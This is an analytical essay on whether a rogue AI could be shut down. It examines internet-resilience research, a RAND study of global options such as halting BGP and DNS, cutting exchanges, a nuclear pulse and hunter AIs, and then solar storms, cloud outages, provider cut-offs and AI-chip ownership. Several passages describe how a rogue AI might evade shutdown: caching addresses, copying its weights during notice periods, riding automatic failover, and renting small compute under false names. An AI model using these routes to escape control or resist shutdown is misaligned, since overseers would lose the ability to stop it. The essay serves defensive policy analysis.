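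Deleting a random 5% of the nodes had almost no effect on the network with hubs, because nearly all the deleted nodes had few connections. Deleting the best-connected 5% doubled the average number of steps between two nodes. Deleting about 18%, again starting with the best connected, broke the network into isolated fragments. The network without hubs broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes, and the order of deletion made little difference.

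Albert and colleagues repeated the test on a real map of 6,209 autonomous systems. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average number of steps between networks, and removing about 3%, or roughly 190 networks, broke the map into disconnected pieces. If the same threshold held for the 83,739 autonomous systems that APNIC counted in 2025, an attacker would have to remove about 2,500.

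Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived a formula for the random case. Let κ be the mean of the squared number of links per node, divided by the mean number of links. The network falls apart once it has lost a random fraction of its nodes equal to

1 − 1/(κ − 1).

A link is more likely to lead to a well-connected node than to a poorly connected one, and a node reached by following a link has κ links on average. One of those is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 onward links. If a fraction *p* of all nodes fails at random, about (κ − 1)(1 − *p*) of the onward links still lead to working nodes. When that number drops below one, most paths soon reach a dead end and the network breaks up.

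With κ = 5, the network survives until it has lost 75% of its nodes, and with κ = 20, until about 95%. Cohen and colleagues estimated that κ for a network like the internet is roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. A network of a million nodes would therefore have a κ of 100 and survive until it had lost about 99% of them.

Hubs raise κ steeply because the formula squares each node's number of links. If every node has four links, κ is 4 and the threshold is 67%. If 99% of nodes have three links and 1% have 103, the average is still four, but κ is about 29 and the threshold is 96%. If an attacker deleted that 1%, the same formula implies that the remaining nodes would stay connected, but the network would break up after losing only another third of its nodes at random.

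The formula assumes that nodes are linked at random, given the number of links each has, and that loops can be ignored. It also counts a network as surviving if it still has a connected core. A network that has lost 95% of its nodes may meet that standard even if its core is tiny and severely overloaded.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, replied that engineers don't build the internet around hubs of this kind. A router can handle only so much traffic per second, so the more links it has, the slower each must be. Long-distance fibre is expensive, so companies gather traffic at the edges and carry it between cities on a few very fast lines. Routers with hundreds of links therefore sit at the edge, serving many customers with slow connections, and if one of these routers fails, only its own customers are disconnected. Doyle and colleagues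 had an exact plan of an American academic network, whose backbone was a sparse mesh joining routers in 11 cities, with no hub.

They also compared two model networks with the same distribution of links per router. One put the routers with the most links in the middle, as the hub theory predicts, and the other put them at the edge. The second could carry about 118 times as much traffic. Even after losing many of its most important routers, it outperformed the undamaged hub network.

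The two sides were partly looking at different maps, since Albert and colleagues tested a map of organisations while Doyle and colleagues studied routers. *Towards attack tolerant networks*, though, written 18 years after Albert's paper, still credits it with exposing a weakness in the router network. A large autonomous system may own routers in dozens of countries. A bomb could destroy a few of them, but an order to the company's head office might stop them all. Doyle's reply is therefore a strong argument against the idea of breaking the internet by force, but a weaker one against a shutdown by command. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* simulated attacks on three maps of organisations and found that robustness depended on how the well-connected networks were linked to each other, as well as on the number of links.

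Doyle and colleagues think the internet's real weakness is in its shared protocols. If a component fails and disappears, its neighbours detect the loss and send traffic another way, but they keep relying on a component that stays connected and misbehaves. Worms and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with requests, exploit this. Iran's shutdown of January 2026 did too, because the state carrier kept announcing routes that it had blocked. A worldwide shutdown would probably also require large networks to misuse the protocols.

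### Stopping the routes

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025, RAND PE-A4361-1) is the most detailed analysis of this question. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. The study covers only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could take alone and quickly. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and the study examines what would have to be true for each to succeed.

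One option is to stop BGP through the Tier 1 networks, the large carriers that can reach the entire internet by exchanging traffic with each other without paying. Vermeer expects that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if all of them withdrew their routes at once. They could also reject all incoming routes and ignore their neighbours' withdrawals, a fault that prolonged a large outage in 2020.

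For this to stop a rogue AI, three assumptions must hold:

- The US government can take control of nearly all the Tier 1 networks at the same moment.
- Those networks can halt their routing quickly once it has control.
- The AI can't set up fast routes of its own through smaller carriers and private networks.

No official list of Tier 1 networks exists, and most are probably based outside the United States. Other networks set their own routing policies, and their monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might undo it automatically. Vermeer especially doubts the last assumption, since a capable AI might easily route traffic through systems it already controlled.

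Another reason to doubt that stopping the Tier 1 networks would be enough is that the biggest content companies have their own private links, fibre and undersea cables, as Vermeer says when discussing exchange points. Those links don't depend on a Tier 1 network, so much of the traffic between big technology companies and their users' phone companies could continue. An AI running on a large company's machines might keep almost all its connections.

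Vermeer also considers attacking the digital certificates that networks can use to check each other's route announcements. These certificates trace back to five regional registries, which makes them a rare central point. But invalid certificates don't affect networks that don't check them, and few networks use the strictest version of the system. In a 2022 survey of members of a routing-security group, which was not a representative sample, only 15% had even reviewed or tried an early version of it.

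### Stopping the directory

Vermeer thinks DNS may be easier to stop than BGP. Twelve organisations operate its root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are all friendly to the United States. If all 12 shut down their servers or gave false answers, look-ups would eventually fail across the world.

The government would have to control all 12 operators and make the change reach nearly 2,000 copies of the root servers. It would then have to wait up to two days for the answers stored in resolvers to expire. Vermeer expects most look-ups to fail after about a day, which may be slightly early, because only half of the stored answers would have expired by then if resolvers had last refreshed them at random times. Many network administrators also keep their own copy of the root file and could use it for longer.

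The assumption that the AI needs DNS is harder to defend, because software can store the numeric addresses itself. A list of 100 million names and their addresses, at 50 bytes per entry, would take up five gigabytes, about half a percent of the space needed for a leading model's weights. A rogue AI that expected an attack on DNS could save such a list beforehand, though parts of it would go out of date. The attack would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to coordinate a response from most of the services they reach by name.

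### Unplugging exchanges and cables

Cutting physical connections would avoid the trouble with protocols, because no software can send data down a disconnected fibre. But Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,500 internet exchange points and more than 600 existing and planned undersea cables. Disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between governments. Vermeer considers a complete physical disconnection impossible on any timescale that would help.

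A partial disconnection is more realistic, because traffic is concentrated in relatively few places. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Some regions might lose contact with the rest of the world.

Disrupted traffic may still get through, however. Each large exchange spreads its equipment over several buildings, so there may be no single place to disconnect it. Companies also exchange much of their traffic through private links, and satellites and overland lines would still work. Two cable cuts in the Baltic in 2024 had almost no effect on users. Many simultaneous cuts would have a much larger effect, but nobody has measured how large.

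If the damage slowed a one-gigabit-per-second connection to a hundredth of its normal speed, copying one terabyte of model weights would take about nine days instead of a little over two hours. That delay would hinder an AI that was trying to spread and give people time to act. The slowdown would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating, because text messages need hardly any capacity.

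### A nuclear pulse

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Radiation from each explosion knocks electrons out of molecules in the upper air, and these electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse as they move through the Earth's magnetic field. The pulse has three parts. The first, called E1, is very fast and intense, and induces high voltages in wires. The second resembles lightning. The third, E3, is slower and can damage long power lines and the equipment attached to them. Vermeer concentrates on E1 because it could destroy the electronics an AI runs on.

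The E1 field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre at its strongest, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire. It is uncertain whether this would destroy a server. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field to about a tenth, which would reduce the 500 volts to 50, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Large data centres may be better shielded than homes and offices. Vermeer concludes that only a real explosion could show what the pulse would do. According to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific in 1962, but modern data centres did not exist then.

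One explosion would not go far either. A single pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the maximum field. Only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three-quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it with a strong pulse would take

(0.10 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

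Covering all of it would take 1,500 explosions. Vermeer estimates that the contiguous United States alone would need 50 to 100. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the air that the next one needs to produce its pulse, and nobody knows how long the gaps would have to be. Targeting only data centres would take far fewer weapons, but it would require knowing which ones the AI was using.

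Even if the weapons worked, the attack would have to harm the AI more than it harmed people. It would probably cripple the electricity grids people would need to fight whatever survived. An AI with backups on shielded machines might recover before people did. The launches would also look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions could be met, and points out that if officials knew where the AI was, they could cut the power there instead.

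### Solar storms

The sun sometimes causes a natural version of the pulse's slow third part by throwing out a cloud of magnetised particles, which takes between 13 hours and five days to reach the Earth. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long conductors such as power lines. The largest geomagnetic storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, set fire to telegraph equipment. A smaller storm in 1989 brought down Quebec's electricity grid.

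A solar storm is one of the few events that might damage the internet on several continents in a single day, though nobody could use one to shut it down deliberately. Abdu Jyothi (2021), in *Solar Superstorms*, warned that a severe storm could cause outages lasting months. The electric currents that a storm induces don't affect glass fibres, which carry light. But a long undersea cable also has a copper conductor, which supplies about one ampere to amplifiers, called repeaters, placed every 50 to 150 kilometres. Abdu Jyothi cited estimates that a strong storm could induce 100 amperes or more. A single failed repeater can disable the whole cable. Estimates of the chance of a Carrington-sized storm range from 1.6% to 12% per decade.

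Since nobody knew how often repeaters would fail, Abdu Jyothi tried a range of assumptions. In a severe scenario, the repeater failure rate was 100% on cables that reach beyond 60 degrees of latitude, 10% on cables that reach between 40 and 60 degrees, and 1% on the rest. This disabled 43% of undersea cables and cut the United States off from Europe, while Singapore kept several of its links. Dividing all the failure rates by ten reduced the loss to about 10% of cables.

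The results depend heavily on those assumed rates. If repeaters are 150 kilometres apart and fail independently, a simple calculation gives the following chances of losing a cable:

| Length of cable | Repeaters | If 0.1% of repeaters fail | If 1% fail | If 10% fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 km | 6 | 0.6% | 6% | 47% |
| 3,000 km | 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 9,000 km | 60 | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |

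At the lowest rate a solar storm would be a nuisance, and at the highest it would cut nearly every ocean crossing.

The main reply came from Google, which could measure its own undersea cables. Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues (2022), in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, compared a month of voltage records from four ocean cables with readings from magnetic observatories near their ends. The extra voltage rose almost in proportion to rapid changes in the magnetic field. The researchers estimated that a Carrington-sized storm would add just under 1,000 volts. The power supplies on one Atlantic cable had about 6,000 volts to spare, because each end can run the whole cable if the other fails. Repeaters also contain components that divert surges of up to about 700 amperes. They concluded that the cables would survive and that the greater danger to the internet was the loss of electricity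 on land.

This is better evidence than assumed failure rates, but it relies on a long extrapolation. A fairly strong storm in Google's records added only 10 volts to one cable. The only measurement from an extreme storm came from an Atlantic cable in 1989. Castellanos and colleagues put the peak at about 300 volts above normal, but *Validating SCUBAS Predictions of Geomagnetically Induced Voltage in Submarine Cables* (Chakraborty, Hartinger and colleagues, 2026) gives surges of up to 700 volts. The cable kept working, though its voltage control was at its limit. Castellanos and colleagues assume that the Carrington storm was two to three times as strong as the 1989 storm. Scaling up the 700-volt figure would give 1,400 to 2,100 volts, still well within the 6,000 available on the modern cable.

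Researchers also disagree about where the voltage comes from. Google's team found no link between a cable's length and its extra voltage, and inferred that only the coasts mattered because deep seawater shields the rest. *An examination of geomagnetic induction in submarine cables* (Boteler, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) argues that voltage builds up along the cable as well as at its ends, which would make very long cables more exposed than Google's team believed. *An investigation of geomagnetic effects on modern submarine cables*, by Chakraborty, Boteler and colleagues, compares their model with records from a Pacific cable and finds that the model underestimated the highest voltages. It leaves the effect of a Carrington-sized storm to future work.

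Their records came from the storm of May 2024. By one common measure, it was the second strongest since the space age began, after the 1989 storm (*Interplanetary Causes and Impacts of the 2024 May Superstorm on the Geosphere*, 2024). The 2024 storm caused local disruptions and voltage fluctuations but no reported widespread outages (*Ionospheric Response to the May 11, 2024, Geomagnetic Superstorm over Ecuador*, 2025). This is mildly reassuring, but the 1989 storm was stronger, and Abdu Jyothi's comment to The Washington Post is still true: "We've never experienced one of the extreme case events" (*Is the 'internet apocalypse' nigh?*, 2023).

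If Google's team is right, a great solar storm would leave most undersea cables intact but stop many of the machines at either end. Abdu Jyothi cites a study in which a Carrington-sized storm leaves 20 to 40 million Americans without electricity, some for up to two years. Such a storm could also damage satellites, including those in low orbits like Starlink's. All of this would disrupt both an AI and everyone trying to deal with it.

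### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes two kinds, both narrow tools with little or no freedom to set their own goals.

"Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would need to break into computers and to change themselves faster than the AI could learn to remove them. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards. But the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first, so Vermeer suggests the designers might leave it out, which would mean nobody could shut down the vermin either.

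A "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to defeat an opponent that adapts while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these two requirements may be incompatible, because a tool with strict limits could lose to an opponent without any. The hunter would have one big advantage, because its makers could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to scrape together computing power from hacked machines.

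Vermeer judges these tools more likely to work than the pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. The hunter is the only option in the study designed to find and delete copies one by one. It could do so only on machines it could reach, so it would miss a copy on an unplugged portable drive.

The hunter also conflicts with the other measures because it can't spread once officials shut down the internet. But if they release it first, the rogue AI can keep copying itself during the hunt. Vermeer suggests releasing the hunter and then shutting down connections to limit whatever is left, with the nuclear pulse as a last resort. Officials would have to decide when to move from one measure to the next without knowing how many copies remained.

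### Containing an AI and removing it

Stopping BGP, DNS or the exchanges would only cut an AI system's connections. Vermeer writes that stopping BGP would "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI". Every copy would keep running in its own data centre, as computers in Iran did through 88 days of shutdown. People would then have to find and remove the copies, and organise that work without the internet. If they restored service too early, the surviving copies could contact each other again.

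Containment could still help a great deal. An AI that can't reach new machines stops spreading, and each isolated copy is limited to the hardware it already has. But someone must then deal with the copies where they are. Vermeer's study deliberately excludes the measures that would do this. It leaves out local steps such as cutting power to data centres or separating one network from another, as well as strikes on power stations and computing sites, because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

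The study therefore does not prove that nobody could stop a rogue AI. Vermeer tested the hardest case, in which the AI is already spreading around the world and the United States acts alone, in a hurry and without earlier agreements. Supporters of an off switch want governments to act in nearly the opposite conditions, with a few known sites and arrangements made in advance. Vermeer also advises governments to plan together, so that they could respond locally and quickly in many countries and would have less need for a global measure that might not work.

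How quickly officials could act would depend on how well they understood what was happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* crisis exercise, one of the first things participants needed to find out was who was behind the attack. Suppose officials knew that an AI was responsible and that it was running in 40 data centres in 12 countries. Those governments could order the operators to cut the power, which is a far smaller task than persuading every large carrier in the world to stop routing traffic. If the AI was running on thousands of ordinary machines that nobody had identified, officials would not know which ones to switch off, and shutting down the internet would not identify them.

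## What cloud concentration means when a provider or data centre fails

Officials who know where an AI system is running could order the data centre's owner to turn it off. Whether that ends the service depends on how easily the system can restart in another building or with another company. Nobody has tried this on a dangerous AI, but data centres and cloud providers fail fairly often. Software faults have stopped services across whole continents, Iranian drones have wrecked data centres in the Gulf, and providers have sometimes deliberately cut off a customer.

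### How concentrated the cloud is

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists the largest providers' shares of that spending.

| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
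| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The top three providers had a combined market share of 61%, down from 62% a year earlier. Google has gained share mostly from Amazon, and the market is about as concentrated as it was. SpaceX (3%) and Anthropic (2%) entered the top ten for the first time, although Anthropic also rents computing from other providers.

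These shares measure only what businesses spend on rented computing. They leave out the machines that companies such as Meta run for themselves, and they count a dollar spent on storing old invoices the same as a dollar spent on AI chips. The remaining 39% of the market is worth about $65 billion a quarter, spread over dozens of companies, any of which might take a customer that the big three had refused.

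The market for reverse proxies is also concentrated. A reverse proxy stands between a website's visitors and its servers, filtering out attacks and delivering stored copies of pages. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) reports that 23.9% of all websites used Cloudflare's reverse proxy on 16 July 2026. Cloudflare's share was 83.9% among sites with a reverse proxy that W3Techs could identify, so it has few serious competitors.

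That 23.9% counts every site equally, whether it belongs to a national bank or a village choir with its own domain name, so it does not measure Cloudflare's share of internet traffic. W3Techs' *Technologies Overview* explains that a site qualifies if any of its pages uses the technology, and that all the blogs hosted on wordpress.com count as one site.

### Virginia, 20 October 2025

AWS's region in northern Virginia failed because of a fault in the software that updates its entries in DNS, the internet's address directory. The affected entry belonged to DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. The machines that run DynamoDB keep changing, so the list of addresses in its DNS entry has to change too. One program writes plans for which machines to list, and three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, put those plans into effect.

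AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of the three copies got in each other's way:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, which was true at that moment, and began working through its list of entries unusually slowly.
2. Meanwhile a second copy applied a much newer plan to every entry and started deleting old plans.
3. The slow copy reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
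4. The second copy deleted that old plan as out of date, which removed every address from the entry.

The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. AWS had placed the copies in three zones so that the system would keep working if it lost one. But all three wrote to the same entry, and the fault arose because there was more than one copy.

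The times below are local time in Virginia.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:48 am | DynamoDB's name stops leading to any address |
| 3:38 am | Engineers trace the trouble to DNS |
| 5:25 am | They finish restoring the directory entries |
| 7:14 am | They start restarting the system that manages AWS's physical servers, which has jammed |
| 9:21 am | Newly started machines are waiting too long for their network settings |
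| 12:36 pm | Engineers disable an automatic safeguard that is taking sound machines out of service |
| 4:50 pm | Customers can again start new machines normally |
| 5:20 pm | The last of the main services recovers |

The directory was broken for 2 hours and 37 minutes, and the after-effects lasted almost 12 hours more. The after-effects began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it by checking in every few minutes. The check relied on DynamoDB, so leases expired across the region while the database was unavailable. When it returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that each attempt timed out before it finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.

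A backlog of network settings then built up. New machines started before their settings arrived, and an automatic health check repeatedly switched between classing them as faulty and healthy. In response, an automatic safeguard began removing working capacity, until engineers turned it off.

Throughout this time, machines that customers had started before 2:48 am stayed healthy. An AI model already running on some of them would have kept running, unless its own software needed DynamoDB, but it would have found it very hard to spread to new machines in the region until the afternoon. A provider could deliberately freeze the supply of new machines while it searched the existing ones for a rogue AI. That would still harm customers, though less than cutting the power would. That morning, people phoning companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence, partly because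 the systems behind it could not get the machines they needed.

The failure also affected customers in other regions. Some could not sign in to AWS's control panel. Users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, had trouble in every region for about an hour and a half because a defect made the service look up certain users in Virginia. Customers who kept live copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

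### One file, sent everywhere

Four weeks later, a different mistake stopped most of the traffic through Cloudflare worldwide. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file that its software uses to tell human visitors from bots. The file lists the features of a request that a machine-learning model uses, normally about 60. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, because people who run bots change their methods quickly.

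At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed who could see certain tables in a database. The query that builds a file of features for Cloudflare's traffic software had been written on the assumption that only one set of tables would be visible. After the change, it returned results from two sets and filled the file with duplicates. The software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, so it crashed when the file exceeded that limit, and visitors to customers' websites got an error page from about 11:20.

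Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again every few minutes, which internal errors rarely cause. This happened because they were updating the database in stages, so the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used. They also suspected an attack because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down by coincidence. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files, and by 14:30 they had put an old one in place and most traffic was flowing. Everything worked again at 17:06.

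Cloudflare's presence at hundreds of internet exchanges gave no protection here, because every Cloudflare site used the same file. Customers' own servers were working, but visitors could not reach them by the usual path, and most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change it.

Some customers evidently found other ways around the outage. The day after, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask themselves, such as whether anyone had made emergency changes to DNS or routing, or opened accounts with new suppliers "just for now", and whether there was a plan to undo them. Temporary workarounds can easily become permanent, and whoever later tries to cut the service off may not know about them.

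Cloudflare responded partly by planning more kill switches, so that it could turn off a single feature across its whole network. It had another, smaller failure on 20 February 2026, when the routes of some customers who bring their own internet addresses disappeared from BGP. It has since finished a large engineering project that includes safer ways of changing its configuration. If changes now go out in smaller steps, a bad file should do less damage before someone notices. Releasing changes in steps could also delay an urgent order to block something everywhere, unless the kill switches bypass that process.

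### Drones over the Gulf

The most serious cloud failure of 2026 came from physical damage to data centres. At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, in the first days of the war with Iran, something hit an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates. AWS first said that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Almost 36 hours passed before the company confirmed that drones had struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS also reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out the fires, according to the statement published in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026).

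*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attack and said it had targeted Amazon for supporting the US military. Strategists had written about missile attacks on rivals' data centres as a way to stop an AI project, but Iran attacked commercial data centres as part of an ordinary war.

The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three availability zones. Most backup plans allow for the loss of only one, because allowing for two costs much more. Suppose a service needs 60 machines to cope with its busiest hour. It must keep 30 in each zone, or 90 in total, to survive the loss of any one zone, since the remaining two have to do all the work. It must keep 60 in each, or 180 in total, to survive the loss of any two. Few companies would pay for three times the machines they need to guard against something that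 had never happened before the strikes.

AWS keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometres of each other, so an attacker with drones can treat them as a single target area. On 2 March the third zone was working normally, but some of its services had trouble because they relied on the two damaged zones. w.media counted at least 25 AWS services down in the two countries and 34 more working badly.

Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, names three large banks among those affected: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank. Careem, an app that millions of people in the Emirates use for taxis and food, also went down. AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups held elsewhere and to redirect their users to Europe, the United States or Asia.

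Many did so within days. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reported soon after the strikes that Careem, the delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and two payment firms were working again, while Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact centre were still down. EnterpriseAM's own website had also gone down. It came back after moving to another AWS region, and staff replaced the missing material by hand from the company's own computers.

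Other customers could not move to data centres abroad because of data-residency laws, which often forbid government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep their data in another country. Christian says these customers have to wait out the failure, and thinks governments may eventually change the laws to allow foreign backups. The same laws make an AI model easier to switch off if they confine it to one country and its users obey them, because there are no copies abroad to stop.

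A second disruption hit AWS's Bahrain region in late March. AWS blamed nearby drone activity but did not confirm any direct damage (Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026)). In April a second Bahrain zone failed and took the whole region offline. At the end of April, 37 services in the Emirates were still listed as disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs there to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). It had stopped the relevant billing for a region that it said could not reliably support its customers' programs (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

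On 15 September AWS said it could not restore some customer data in the Emirates and Bahrain, in two announcements quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). In the Emirates, it could not restore anything stored only in one of the three zones, and it was still working on the other two, including the one that had survived the first attack. In Bahrain, it could not restore anything stored only in that region. The damage there had spread across several zones and was more than even AWS's multi-zone services could withstand, as InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) also reported. AWS promised Bahrain's customers another update in early 2027.

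So a data-centre failure can destroy data. Neither company reported data loss after the software faults in Virginia and at Cloudflare. Only customers who had kept their data in one place lost it for good. AWS said that most customers had already re-established themselves in other regions, from backups or by copying whatever they could still reach.

A failure in a single building can disrupt a country's internet in peacetime too. On 10 September 2026, a power failure in Honduras at one interconnection facility, where networks connect to each other, cut the country's web traffic by 63%, although the servers people were trying to reach were undamaged.

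### When the provider wants the customer gone

In all these cases, the company running the machines was trying to get them working again. Providers sometimes stop a service deliberately, which is closer to what would happen in an AI emergency.

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account the following night because of posts that encouraged violence. The site went offline as announced. Apple and Google had already removed its app from their stores, and other suppliers dropped it as well. AWS had promised to preserve Parler's data so that the company could move, and the site was back online with new hosting on 15 February, five weeks later.

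Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, had a shorter interruption. The European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft cut off its email and other office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, reportedly moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and had its Microsoft services back by the end of the month. Its refinery did not run on Microsoft's machines, so the company could continue its main business throughout.

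The third case moved much more slowly. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the services it supplied to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 had already moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer it to AWS. The newspaper put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes.

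A provider can close an account in minutes, so how much data the customer can save depends on how much warning it gets. These customers had about a day, apparently none, and seven weeks. A day is enough to copy an AI model elsewhere. Over a gigabit line, Parler's notice period would have been long enough to send a leading model's weights to ten places. Unit 8200 reportedly moved thousands of times as much data as one such model before Microsoft acted.

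All three customers were also easy to find, because each was a known organisation with accounts in its own name. The provider only had to decide whether to act. A rogue AI might rent machines under many false names from several companies, or use the accounts of customers it had hacked. Investigators at competing providers would have to work out which accounts belonged together before anyone could close them.

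### If the customer were an AI system

An AI company's service is about as easy to interrupt as a bank's app. Engineers accidentally stopped most of Cloudflare's traffic with one faulty file, and people trying to stop a service could presumably do it at least as fast. We can learn very little from such accidents about how hard it would be to keep a service off, because everyone involved was working to restore it.

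Much of that work is automatic, because companies set up their systems so that when one site fails, another takes over. If an AI system were ordered off in one data centre, it could therefore restart in another region a few minutes later, just as it would after a fire. To prevent this, engineers would have to disable the recovery software before they turned off the machines. AWS's engineers did something similar in Virginia at 12:36 pm, but only after about four hours of connection errors, which one of their own safeguards had made worse. They had written the software themselves, and an outside official with a court order would know far less about what restarts what.

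It also matters who controls the system. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models in June 2026, the company turned them off itself with every provider it used, so the cloud providers did not have to act. Anthropic also had no reason to bring the models back secretly somewhere else. Cloud providers would be the main hope for stopping a system if its developer refused to turn it off, a thief had the weights, or the system was acting on its own. In those cases the customer would look for a new host, as Parler did, and might not tell the new host what it was.

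Defenders of the off switch can fairly reply that a large AI service is harder to move than a taxi app. Careem needed ordinary servers, which AWS had plenty of in its other regions, but a popular AI model needs thousands of AI chips, and nearly all of those are already in use. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that sells AWS's services, told Haranas after the September announcement that people don't realise how scarce computing for AI is. If a provider shut down a major AI service, the developer might take months to find enough chips elsewhere, and other companies would notice a customer asking for that many.

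The scarcity protects much less against a small system. One copy of a model can run on a few chips, which many providers could supply as a routine order. If all of AWS failed tomorrow, hospitals, banks and AI companies with tens of millions of users would suffer immediately, but a rogue AI with a copy on eight rented chips at a minor provider might lose nothing. Concentration gives the big providers power especially over big customers, so a rogue AI would have good reason to stay small.

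The Gulf strikes are the best evidence that destroying buildings can destroy the last copy of data. If a model's weights had existed only in AWS's Bahrain region in February 2026, their owner would no longer be able to access them. But few developers would keep a file in only one region when it cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and fits on a portable drive. AWS also said only that it could not restore access to the data. That is enough for a customer deciding whether to keep waiting, but an inspector who needed to be sure that a dangerous model was gone would still have to go into the ruins and account for the disks.

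## How much hardware an AI system needs and where copies could run

A popular AI service needs thousands of chips, but one copy of a model needs far fewer. So a rogue AI might be able to run outside the data centres of the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips. Whether it could depends on how small a useful copy can be and how many suitable machines exist elsewhere.

### Who owns the chips

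AI chips differ a lot in speed, so the research group Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the arithmetic a single Nvidia H100 chip can do each second. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google held about 5 million units at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which puts the total at around 20 million. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting Epoch AI's other estimates.

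| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 5% |
| Everyone else | 4.7 million | 24% |

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of that last group, which includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The table is also a year old. Sales of computing power have been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so the total has probably more than doubled since.

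Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' combined share of the world's AI computing power rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. But the number of chips owned by others also rose. If the world's stock grew as fast as sales did, it multiplied by about five over that period, and the 29% that others held at the end was nearly four times as much computing power as the 37% they held at the start. For a small AI system that needs somewhere to run, the number of those chips matters more than their share of the total.

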